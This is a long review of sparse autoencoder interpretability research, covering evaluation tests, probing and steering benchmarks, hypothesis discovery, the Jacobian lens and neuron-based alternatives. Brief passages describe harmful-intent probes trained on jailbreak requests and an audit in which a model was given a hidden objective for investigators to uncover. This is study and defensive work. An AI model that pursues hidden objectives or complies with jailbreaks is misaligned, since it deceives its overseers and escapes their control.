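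Spurious correlation removal did much worse. In this test, a classifier learns from biased examples, such as a set in which every doctor is male. The researcher then switches off the latents most linked to gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Chanin included a perfect dictionary with the exact feature directions and strengths, and it scored below 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders. When the researcher switched off 500 latents instead of the usual 10, better autoencoders tended to score lower. On Gemma-2-2B, some scores on this test and a related one fell during training. Chanin recommends dropping both tests.

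The remaining tests are best at distinguishing autoencoders that differ greatly. The tests agreed moderately when ranking four very different autoencoders, with an average correlation of 0.44. For four variants of the Matryoshka type, the correlation was only 0.08, so the choice of test could determine which variant ranked first. Researchers can't check automatic interpretability and RAVEL against known features in this way, because artificial features have no meaning to describe and aren't part of a language model that researchers could edit.

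### Stricter measures

A description based on passages that activate a latent can't reveal the cases the latent misses, such as the word "short" for the "starts with S" latent. Automatic interpretability scores therefore don't measure these misses, and adding random baselines doesn't fix this. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested for such misses directly by giving a language model 15 passages that activate a latent and asking for ten new ones like them. They called the share of new passages that activated the latent its sensitivity.

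In a Gemma Scope dictionary with about a million latents, 1,347 of the tested latents had an interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 responded to at most half of the new passages made to imitate real examples, and 23 to at most a fifth. Poor imitation doesn't seem to be the cause, because human judges who didn't know where each passage came from rated 79% of the failed imitations indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% for real examples.

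The figure of about 6% of well-described latents may be low, because the sample favoured simple ones. Tian and colleagues left out latents that were too rare or needed a long context, which removed 79% of those they had drawn from this dictionary. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, across seven types of autoencoder. Feature absorption would produce this pattern, because it is more common in wide dictionaries.

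*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (October 2026) criticises how interpretability scores sample test passages. Zhang and Wang give the example of a latent that is active on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, but on only 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of text will probably include neither. A description that mentions only Socrates would then look perfect, because predicting "inactive" every time would be correct. Other scores are based on predicting the strength of the activation in fixed steps, but one extreme value can put nearly all the others in the same step.

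In their alternative, called DAME, the judge sees three passages on which the latent has low, medium and high activation, and must put them in order of activation. Guessing would succeed one time in six. To check the method, they built 80 artificial cases in which a false description swapped the conditions for medium and high activation. DAME ranked the true description above the false one in all 80 cases. Scoring in fixed steps did so in 67, and scores based only on whether a latent is active did so in at most 22.

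DAME also samples latents according to how much they contribute to the total activation, because an ordinary average gives a latent that hardly matters the same weight as one involved in most reconstructions. Across more than 600 autoencoders, the judge ordered the passages correctly 61.8% of the time for the quarter of latents that contribute most, and 64.1% for the rest. The difference is small, and Zhang and Wang found no significant one for JumpReLU. It still matters to anyone who uses latents to explain what a model does, because those that contribute most will appear most often in the explanations.

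Besides monosemanticity, Zhang and Wang require a dictionary to be complete, to have no duplicates and no unused latents, and to activate few latents at once. When they checked for duplicates, they found what they call *feature sharding*, in which several latents share nearly the same direction but are active in different contexts. In one autoencoder for Pythia-160M, one latent was active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They were active 316 and 57 times in all, and only seven times together, but their directions had a similarity of 0.74. Adding either direction to the model's activations had nearly the same effect on its predictions, so the model may have one feature where the latents' descriptions suggest two.

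All of these measures still need a baseline. A latent for the word "papers" in an untrained network would probably score well on sensitivity, since it should respond to every new passage that contains the word. Korznikov and colleagues therefore propose that anyone presenting a new type of autoencoder also train the three restricted versions, run the same tests on all of them with several seeds, and report the gap on each test separately.

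## Finding unknown concepts compared with acting on known ones

Random baselines help to show whether an autoencoder has learned anything, but not whether its latents are useful. Latents have mostly performed worse than simpler methods at detecting a chosen concept or making a model write about it, yet researchers keep using them to find patterns they hadn't thought to look for. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that these results are compatible, because autoencoders may be a powerful tool for discovering unknown concepts even if they are a poor choice for acting on known ones.

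"Unknown" here means only that the researcher can't say beforehand which concept answers the question. The concept itself may be familiar. Someone who studies news headlines knows what surprise is, but may not know that it predicts how many people click.

The argument holds only if the failures involve known concepts, the successes involve unknown ones, and a difference between the two kinds of task explains why the results differ.

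### Detecting a known concept

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They took Gemma-2-9B's activation on the last token of each text. They trained probes on the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and compared them with five kinds of classifier that used the raw activations, including a linear probe and a small neural network.

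Someone who tries many methods will find one that wins on some task by luck. To avoid this, the researchers chose the best method for each task on validation data and scored it on separate test data, once with latent-based probes among the options and once without. When training data were plentiful, they chose a latent-based probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including these probes as options slightly lowered average performance.

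The researchers made the tasks harder by cutting the training set to as few as two examples, making one answer rare, or flipping up to half of the labels. Latents gave no average advantage in any of these conditions, although the researchers had expected them to help. On eight tasks where the test texts differed in kind from the training texts, latent-based probes often did worse than ordinary ones.

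In one of those failures, a latent for the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences, where AUC is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Its AUC was only 0.64 on French translations because it wasn't active on the French phrase. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", didn't indicate this limitation.

An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for latents by taking each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of tasks on which latents outperformed ordinary probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% once they also improved how the ordinary probes combined tokens.

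Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, tested a concept of more practical interest, whether a user intends harm. They trained probes on 4,046 requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Some of the harmful requests came with a jailbreak, which is text meant to get the model to comply. Some harmful-looking requests came with an instruction that made them innocent, such as to count the words in the request. The 3,850 requests in the main test came from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

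An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect even on the unfamiliar requests. No single latent matched it. Probes with five or more latents were almost perfect on familiar data but generalised less well. The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought a probe limited to a few meaningful latents would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations helped, but the linear probe still did better. Partly because of these results, the team lowered the priority of autoencoder research.

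### Does probing test the decomposition?

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that these experiments don't test whether a dictionary is clean or complete. Even if an autoencoder split activations perfectly into understandable latents, with nothing missing, a probe limited to a few of them might not generalise much better than an ordinary one. He thought the experiments instead tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts.

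Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that the probing result was only one reason for the decision. Several other practical tests had failed, problems such as absorption and missing features had accumulated, and the few successes seemed either contrived or limited to discovery. Nanda would have accepted scores slightly below those of a linear probe, but he thought a large gap suggested that the autoencoder hadn't found the right concepts, perhaps because harmful intent isn't a single concept in the model.

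Marks's logical point seems right. Kantamneni and colleagues also acknowledge that even the network's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage. A less prominent DeepMind result separates the two issues better. Smith and colleagues found that a linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions generally did only slightly worse than one trained on the original activations. The reconstructions therefore kept most of the information about harmful intent, but no small group of latents carried it in a form that generalised. This counts more against the hope of finding a crisp latent for each useful concept than against the claim that dictionaries are nearly complete.

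The labels also reflect the researchers' concept of harmful intent, which may differ from the model's. One reader of the update suggested predicting the model's own behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request. That would be a fairer test of whether latents match features, because a latent that tracks the model's concept could score well even where that concept differs from the human one.

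### Steering towards a known concept

Steering means changing a model's activations while it writes, so that a chosen concept appears in the text. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of doing this on two layers each of the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. A language model wrote 144 training examples for each concept. Another gave each steered text three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a text rated 0 on any of them scores 0. *AxBench* also measures detection, using the AUC for telling texts with the concept from texts without it.

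| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of finetuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

Difference in means is a very simple method. It subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average activation with it, and uses the result as a direction. It beat latents at both tasks, even though the concepts came from published descriptions of the latents, which should have helped the autoencoders.

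The two rows for latents use the same dictionaries. Choosing latents with labelled examples raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so most of the shortfall came from bad descriptions rather than missing latents. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions often focus on single words and miss broader ideas. The detection test may also have been easy, given how well counting words did. Better detection did not improve steering, though, and linear probes detected concepts very well but steered worse than latents.

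Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, offer a partial rebuttal. They labelled latents with tags, such as "baseball", that users had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums. After filtering out rare tags and latents with little estimated effect on output, they kept the 50 pairs in which the latent's activity in a post best predicted the tag. On several forums, these latents steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, though prompting still did better.

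This is good evidence that some latents steer well but were overlooked because their descriptions were poor. It is weaker evidence that autoencoders can compete with LoRA in general, because the LoRA score came from different concepts and because keeping only the best 50 matches leaves out every concept for which the dictionary has no good latent. The method also needs labelled data, so for this purpose the autoencoder loses its main advantage over a probe.

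### Why a clear description may not predict an effect

A latent's description covers what activates it, but steering depends on the effects of activating it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) measured how consistent those effects are.

Let F stand for all the layers after the autoencoder, which turn an activation into a score for each possible next token. If latent j has value zⱼ and direction dⱼ, removing it from the reconstruction x̂ changes the scores by

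Δ = F(x̂ − zⱼdⱼ) − F(x̂).

The direction of Δ can depend on the rest of the activation and on the earlier text, because later layers include attention and other nonlinear steps. If F were linear, only the size of Δ would vary between inputs. Suppose a latent is active whenever the model should repeat a word from earlier in the prompt. Removing it would lower the score of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so no single direction in the output describes its effect, even though its function is the same in both prompts.

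Hoang and colleagues call such latents pointer-like, after the programming term for a value that records where another value is stored. They call a latent value-like if it relates to fixed information, such as the country a city is in. They looked for both kinds in three autoencoders (ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka) with about 65,000 latents each, trained on one layer of Gemma-2-2B.

The search for pointer-like latents used tasks such as copying random words, applying rules about invented creatures and translating words from examples. It kept the latents that were active on at least 90% of prompts, which gave 239 across all the tasks and autoencoders. In one task, the prompt assigned a label to each set of trigger words. Removing nine TopK latents found this way cut accuracy on that task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other latents of similar frequency and strength left it at 93.6% on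 average.

But the effects of individual latents rarely had a simple pattern. The analysis could classify only 80 of the 239 latents. Of these 80, 74 had diffuse effects, three had effects in one consistent direction, and three had effects confined to a few dimensions.

The researchers used value-like latents that the RAVEL editing test had selected for changing a city's country. Of the 10,632 with enough data, only 25 had one consistent direction. About 19% showed some kind of low-dimensional structure, which was more common in the TopK and Matryoshka autoencoders than in the ReLU one. Most of the rest were diffuse or fitted no category. For example, a latent for France might change the scores of country names in one sentence and of languages in another.

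These counts depend on strict cut-offs, at most 64 inputs per latent, and one layer of a small model. A latent that fitted no category may still have a regular effect that the tests missed. The results show that a researcher can't safely predict a latent's effect from its description, even when the latent is important. They don't show that these latents fail to match features, because a true feature could also have effects that vary with context.

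Jørgensen and Hansen's latents steered well even without the filter for effects on output. This is compatible with Hoang and colleagues' result because the two studies measure different things. A strong push along a "baseball" latent can reliably produce text about baseball while changing the scores of different words in each sentence. Hoang and colleagues would count that as an inconsistent effect, whereas a judge looking for baseball would count it as a success.

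### Generating hypotheses from text

The best-developed case of discovery is HypotheSAEs, a method from Movva and colleagues (2025) for finding what predicts an outcome in a large set of texts, such as how many people engage with a headline. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) sets out its steps:

1. An autoencoder turns an embedding of each text into a sparse list of latent values.
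2. A statistical model, such as a regression that sets most of its coefficients to zero, selects the latents that best predict the outcome.
3. A language model compares texts that strongly activate each selected latent with texts that don't activate it, and describes the difference.

Each description becomes a hypothesis, such as "headlines about protests get more engagement". A language model can then label texts for the concept directly, and the researcher can test whether the labels predict the outcome. Neither step needs the latent, so the test can expose the problem if the latent missed half of the headlines about protests or if its description was wrong.

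The test has to account for the number of latents. With 1,000 latents and a 5% significance threshold, about 50 would seem to predict engagement even if none did. Testing on texts not used in the selection avoids this. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) combines generating many hypotheses with statistical tests designed for large numbers of them. The 2026 extension of HypotheSAEs changes the second step to account for factors the researcher already knows about.

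This case does have a comparison with simpler methods. Peng, Movva and colleagues report that HypotheSAEs produced more statistically significant hypotheses than selecting embedding dimensions directly, prompting a language model, topic modelling or counting short phrases, and that human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. The choice of methods to compare looks fair, but Movva is also an author of the HypotheSAEs paper, so an independent comparison would be useful.

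Other researchers apply the same approach to AI systems. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used it to find differences between chatbots' answers. One hypothesis was that requests for more context are more common in Grok-4's answers than in GPT-5's, and the measured difference was 45.6 points. Another was that tables are more common in GPT-OSS-120B's answers than in a Qwen3 model's, with a difference of 38.1 points. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) introduces SAEfarer, a tool that uses latents to study a text classifier's behaviour, whereas HypotheSAEs is used to study the texts.

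### Does the distinction explain the results?

The failures fit the description because probing and steering both start from a concept that someone has chosen. So does unlearning, another task on which autoencoders have done worse than simpler methods. But Jørgensen and Hansen had some success with known concepts, and Peng, Movva and colleagues don't rule out further success.

Their reasons for the difference vary in strength. They point out that a reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, which puts latents at a disadvantage in detection. But the DeepMind team found this loss was small for harmful intent. Lost information would also hurt discovery, because nobody can discover a concept the dictionary leaves out.

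A better reason is that mistakes do less harm in discovery. A researcher may still get the right idea from a latent that misses half the cases of a concept, but a detector built on that latent fails. This tolerance for misses also makes discovery an easier test to pass. Detection tests measure how many cases a latent misses, but nobody has a list of the concepts that a search for hypotheses should have found. A dictionary could have no latent for the strongest influence on engagement and still yield ten significant hypotheses.

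Success with headlines shows that the latents can describe headlines, not that they match features of the network that produced the embeddings. Even a latent for a single word in an untrained network could supply a correct hypothesis.

A discovery about a network's internals needs a further test. Peng, Movva and colleagues cite Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, who used a close relative of the sparse autoencoder to study how a model completes a rhyme. The first line ended with "grab it". Before the model began the second line, latents for words rhyming with "it" and for "rabbit" were already active, and the line ended in "rabbit". This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, and the researchers confirmed it by intervening on the network. Difference in means could have tested for "rabbit" only after someone had thought of the word.

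### Flawed data and hidden objectives

Some discoveries that seemed to require latents can be made without them. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that separated human text from AI text with an AUC of 0.82, although it was active mainly on punctuation. It could separate them because of a flaw in the data set, in which AI texts usually ended with a full stop and human texts more often ended with a space. They then ran an ordinary linear probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it also responded most to punctuation.

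Something similar happened with CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. One latent disagreed with many of the labels and was often right. Three language models, by majority vote, judged 25% of the labels to be wrong. An ordinary probe also flagged mislabelled sentences, but the latent was considerably more accurate on them.

In DeepMind's study of harmful intent, an early version of the training data had questions only among the harmless requests. Smith and colleagues noticed this because a latent for question marks separated the harmful and harmless requests well. They doubt they would have found the flaw with linear probes alone, though they accept that other methods might have worked. Fixing it also helped the linear probes that later beat the latents. A dictionary can list separately the patterns that a probe may mix into one direction, which is a modest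 advantage for this kind of work.

Audits are closer to what safety researchers want from the method. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and had investigators try to find it, with latents among their tools. Marks later wrote that semantic search, which finds text by meaning and doesn't use the model's activations, was a good baseline in that audit. Marks concluded that training data are easier to understand without interpretability than the researchers had realised. The audit is evidence that latents can help investigators find something they couldn't name in advance, but it gives little reason to think that latents were necessary. The evidence would be stronger if latents helped investigators find an objective that left no readable trace in the training data.

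Marks also describes a use that falls between known and unknown concepts. A researcher may know which concept to remove but have no examples that isolate it, as when every doctor in the training data is male and every nurse female. A probe can't separate profession from gender in such data, but a person can pick out the latents about gender from their descriptions and switch them off. Marks and colleagues had tried this on a set of short biographies. Here again a simple method, deleting gendered words from the text, later did well. Marks took this as a sign that the task was easier than it looked, and still expects latents to help where no such shortcut exists. Another participant in the discussion doubted that such cases would arise often, since researchers could put the same effort into collecting better examples.

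## What expressiveness costs, and the simpler methods that scale further

Ordinary probes have usually matched or beaten latents at detecting a chosen concept, and they have far fewer parameters. For a layer with 4,096-dimensional activations, as in Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe has 4,097 parameters. An autoencoder with 131,072 latents has about 1.07 billion, because each latent has 4,096 encoder weights and 4,096 decoder weights. Autoencoders of this size for all 32 layers would have 34 billion parameters, more than four times as many as the language model.

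Sparse autoencoders also take a lot of computation to run. The encoder computes a score for every latent on every token, even though nearly all the values end up as zero. This takes about 537 million multiplications per token at each layer, so encoders at every layer would need about twice as much computation as the model uses to process the token. A probe at every layer would need about 131,000 multiplications per token in total.

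Training an autoencoder also requires producing the model's activations. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activations from a very small model. Running Llama 3.1 8B over that many tokens takes roughly 1.3 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, more than twice the 5 × 10¹⁹ needed to train one autoencoder on the resulting activations. Saving the activations for reuse takes about 66 terabytes per layer. Google DeepMind reported storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters for Gemma Scope 2, the collection of autoencoders and related tools it released for its Gemma 3 models in December 2025. By comparison, the company's earlier probes for harmful intent needed 4,046 labelled requests.

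### What the extra latents buy

A larger dictionary reconstructs activations better, but with diminishing returns. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured this in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), where they trained TopK autoencoders with up to 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4. For n latents, with k active at a time, their fitted curve has the form

error = A(k) · n^(−b(k)) + F(k).

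As the dictionary grows, the term that contains n shrinks but F(k) stays the same, so the error can't fall below F(k), which only a larger k can reduce. For illustration, suppose each term equals 0.2 and b is 0.16. Halving the term that contains n would take 76 times as many latents and reduce the total error only from 0.4 to 0.3.

*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Riggs and Tegmark, 2024) examines the error left when sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations. One linear map from the activation could predict about half of this error. A feature missing from the dictionary would produce predictable error, because its contribution lies along a fixed direction. The unpredictable half seemed to contain fewer missing features. Larger autoencoders also had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. Some of the error therefore probably comes from the autoencoder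 itself, or from structure that its form can't capture, and adding latents wouldn't remove it.

Even a fairly small reconstruction error can make a model much worse at predicting text. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated the damage from replacing one layer's activations with a leading autoencoder's reconstructions. The model then usually predicted text about as well as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute.

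A simplified curve shows how readers could miss this. Suppose a model's loss is 1.7 plus a term proportional to training compute to the power −0.15, which is close to the curve in DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study. A model with a loss of 2.0 would have had a loss of 2.12 with a tenth of the compute and 2.30 with a hundredth. Many papers instead reported the share of the loss "recovered" relative to setting the activations to zero. If zeroing them raises the model's loss to 10, a reconstruction that raises it to only 2.30 recovers 96% of the difference, although it does as much damage as losing 99% of the training compute.

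In a reply to Bushnaq, Gao agreed that this comparison gives misleadingly big numbers. Neel Nanda agreed, but pointed out that the right scaling curve for a given model is hard to find, so any conversion to compute is rough. The estimate dates from 2024, and newer autoencoders may do less damage.

### Reading activations by their average effect

The Jacobian lens computes its dictionary from the model instead of training one. Anthropic introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). For each token in the vocabulary, the lens gives the direction in activation space that most raises the model's tendency to produce that token, now or later in the text.

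The calculation starts with a small nudge to the activation h at layer ℓ and position t. The nudge changes the final layer's activation at that position and at every later position t′. A table of derivatives, the Jacobian, records how much each number in the final layer changes for each number nudged. The researchers averaged this table over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for all t′ ≥ t.

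They then multiplied J by W, the matrix the model uses to turn its final activation into a score for each token. Each row of WJ is the direction for one token. To read an activation h, they computed Jh, applied the model's usual rescaling, multiplied by W and listed the tokens with the highest scores. The averaging matters because a direction may promote a word in one prompt for reasons specific to that prompt.

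For a layer 4,096 numbers wide, J has 16.8 million entries, 1/64 the size of the autoencoder above. Computing it directly takes one gradient calculation per output dimension per prompt, about 4 million in total. But each calculation covers all the layers at once, and J needs no training run.

In one test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" was prominent in the lens. When they replaced the activation's "Soccer" component with an equal amount of "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". They also split the model's full representation of each of many concepts into a part that a few lens directions could describe and a remainder. The first part held only 6 to 7% of the variance, but swapping it put the new answer among the model's top five on 59% of trials, compared with 5% for an equally large swap of the remainder. Nanda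 replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, as reported in the commentaries that Anthropic invited from Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues.

This is good evidence that the lens finds directions the model uses when it reports what it is thinking of. But researchers still have to choose between decompositions. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so its lens has nearly as many directions as the autoencoder has latents, and infinitely many combinations of these directions add up to the same activation. To get a list of active concepts, the Anthropic researchers looked for a combination of no more than about 25 directions, with no negative coefficients.

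A sparse autoencoder makes the same assumption about the form of an activation. But the lens directions come from the model's vocabulary and gradients, so no sparsity penalty can pull the direction for "labrador" towards the one for "dog". The search for a short list could still return "labrador" alone if the two directions already overlap.

### What the lens cannot see

Each lens direction corresponds to a single token, so the basic method has no direction for a concept that takes several tokens to write, although extensions can handle some of these concepts. The lens's readings are also mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

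Averaging also hides effects that vary between contexts. Suppose a direction raises the score of "yes" by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half. Its average effect is zero, so the lens does not detect it, even if the model depends on it in every context. The latents that Hoang and colleagues found for copying words from the prompt pose a similar problem, because removing one affects a different word each time.

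The model can also use a property without preparing to name it. In another Anthropic test, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage that called for an adjective next. When the researchers asked for the next word, the model supplied an adjective, but the word "adjective" wasn't among the top lens tokens. It appeared there only when they asked which part of speech would come next. The model must have represented the grammatical constraint in both cases.

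The lens can describe at most 10% of the variance in activations under the usual limit on active directions. Sparse autoencoders reproduce far more, so they are more likely to find the grammar and bookkeeping that the lens leaves out. The smaller part that the lens describes may still be more useful to a researcher who wants to know what the model might output but hasn't.

The choice of text matters here as it does for autoencoders. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, computed lenses for several open models and found that changing the text changed the directions. An AI model ran these experiments and wrote most of the article, with some direction from Elie. The article also shows that the number of tokens overstates the variety of the directions. If λᵢ is the variance of the token directions along their i-th principal component, a common estimate of the effective number of dimensions is

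(Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ².

For 4,096 common tokens, this came to between 200 and 600, because related words have similar directions. Two independent calculations for the same model gave dictionaries whose shapes had a similarity of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect match. Dictionaries from different models scored about 0.5 to 0.7. The agreement between repeat calculations is an advantage over training an autoencoder from two seeds, but every repeat uses the same average and would share any error from averaging.

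Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions have very noisy gradients, which corrupt a plain average. Their revised lens groups each layer's activations into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster and learns how to weight the Jacobians. Most of the benefit seems to come from discarding bad clusters. They describe the work as preliminary, but report that the revised lens finds the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably. It is still one linear map per layer, so it still depends on the original assumption that one average effect can describe a direction in every context.

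### The case for using neurons

Neurons require no learned directions. They are the hidden units of a layer's MLP, which processes each token separately. Each neuron computes a number and adds that number times a fixed vector to the residual stream. Researchers turned to dictionaries because so many neurons seemed polysemantic, but in October 2026 Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they had misread the evidence.

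Much of the argument concerns InceptionV1, an image model in which early examples of polysemantic neurons were found. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, retrained it with architectural changes that help deep layers learn, and found that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. The model's size and training data stayed the same, so the original neurons probably didn't mix features because the model had too few neurons.

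For language models, Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each sign a pole. Preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B suggested that about 90% of poles have one main function and another 7% have two related ones. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found that only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model were interpretable.

The 90% figure depends a good deal on what counts as one job. Early in training, one neuron detected "iy". It then came to detect "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the string "iy". Cammarata counts this as one job with offshoots, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might count two. Cammarata acknowledges that the share also depends on how weak an activation one includes, and presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

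Finding that each neuron represents a single feature wouldn't rule out superposition either. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* argues that these are separate questions. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons, each of which adds its own vector to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. Those vectors can't all be orthogonal, even if every neuron represents a single feature. Cammarata's evidence therefore weakens the case for training autoencoders on MLP neurons more than the case for training them on the residual stream.

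### How many neurons a model needs

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (November 2026), Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal et al. tested whether neurons are sparse enough to study directly. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its neurons into groups called experts and uses a router to choose a few experts for each token. They kept the strongest 7.8% of the activations in the chosen experts (320 of 4,096 in each layer) and set the rest to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%.

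They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron they studied. Given a description, a judge could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is an easy test because most random text has nothing to do with the neuron's subject. Two harder tests also went well. Activations simulated from the descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing a neuron, at least where the neuron was strongly active. The agents could also write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

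On the simplified curve above, a 2.9% rise, from 2.0 to about 2.06, is equivalent to losing about two-thirds of the training compute. That is still much better than Bushnaq's estimate for autoencoders, even though it comes from removing neurons in every layer at once. But the two edits aren't quite comparable, because the autoencoder edit replaces the residual stream, including everything the attention heads have written to it.

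A single model can't show what happens with scale. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, therefore measured how many neurons each of 23 open models has to keep to stay within the same 2.9% rise. The models ranged from 270 million to 35 billion parameters. In each of the four families of dense models, which have no router, the share of neurons needed fell as the models grew. In Gemma 3, it went from 37.9% to 21.5%. The number of neurons rose in every family:

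| Family | Parameters | Growth in parameters | Neurons kept per token | Growth in neurons kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 100× | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 23× | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 7× | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 4× | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

So larger models use a smaller fraction of their neurons, but researchers have more neurons to read. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 4,600 neurons per layer for each token, across 62 layers. In Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than 300 latents were active in a layer on average, though the reconstructions were imperfect. Using neurons avoids training a dictionary but produces much longer descriptions.

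The post also qualifies the 7.8% figure. Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert alone. This is a group of neurons that is always on, and including it in the count raises the share of active neurons their rule keeps to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, because an expert that receives only certain tokens can respond only to those. Grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering method made neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai hasn't yet repeated this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

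Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits, the sets of units behind a particular behaviour, are as sparse when traced with neurons as with latents. This is compatible with the large counts above, because keeping all of a model's predictions nearly intact requires every neuron that matters to any of them, while explaining one behaviour may require only a small fraction of those neurons.

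### What neurons write

Most descriptions of neurons are based on the inputs that activate them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) instead uses the Jacobian lens to read what each neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the Gospel of John, and in both cases it adds "John". An existing automatic description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention the name.

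In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time. Tests that moved neurons' outputs from one layer to another showed that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. These results address part of the complaint about polysemanticity, since a neuron that responds to several subjects can still have one readable effect. However, the results are limited by the lens, which would not show a second contribution that has no single word or no consistent average effect.

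*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tests neurons on practical tasks, choosing them by their descriptions, the passages that activate them most and their lens readings. This method needs no training or labels. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons are therefore a strong baseline for sparse autoencoders, since both let a researcher search for concepts without labels.

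*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, however, reports that principal components explained AlexNet, an early image model, more completely and clearly than its neurons did. Cammarata's results suggest that how well neurons explain a model may depend on its architecture, so AlexNet is weak evidence about current language models.

Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) still think neurons need to be taken apart, but their method in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* does this without running the model on any text. It rotates a neuron's weights until a few words in the vocabulary get extreme scores and the rest stay near zero. This takes very little compute, but it assumes that a coherent concept will show up as a few words.

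### Descriptions in ordinary language

Natural language autoencoders are more expressive than sparse autoencoders but need much more compute. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list of latents with text. One copy of the language model receives an activation in place of a token and generates a description of up to about 500 tokens. Another copy, cut off at the layer under study, reconstructs the activation from that description. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

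The reward doesn't require the text to make sense to a person, and in some early runs the descriptions became garbled while the explained variance rose. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries of passages written by Claude Opus 4.5, which was asked for the four or five features most important for predicting what comes next, each in about 5 to 15 words. A further penalty kept the text readable. The initial training gave an explained variance of 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

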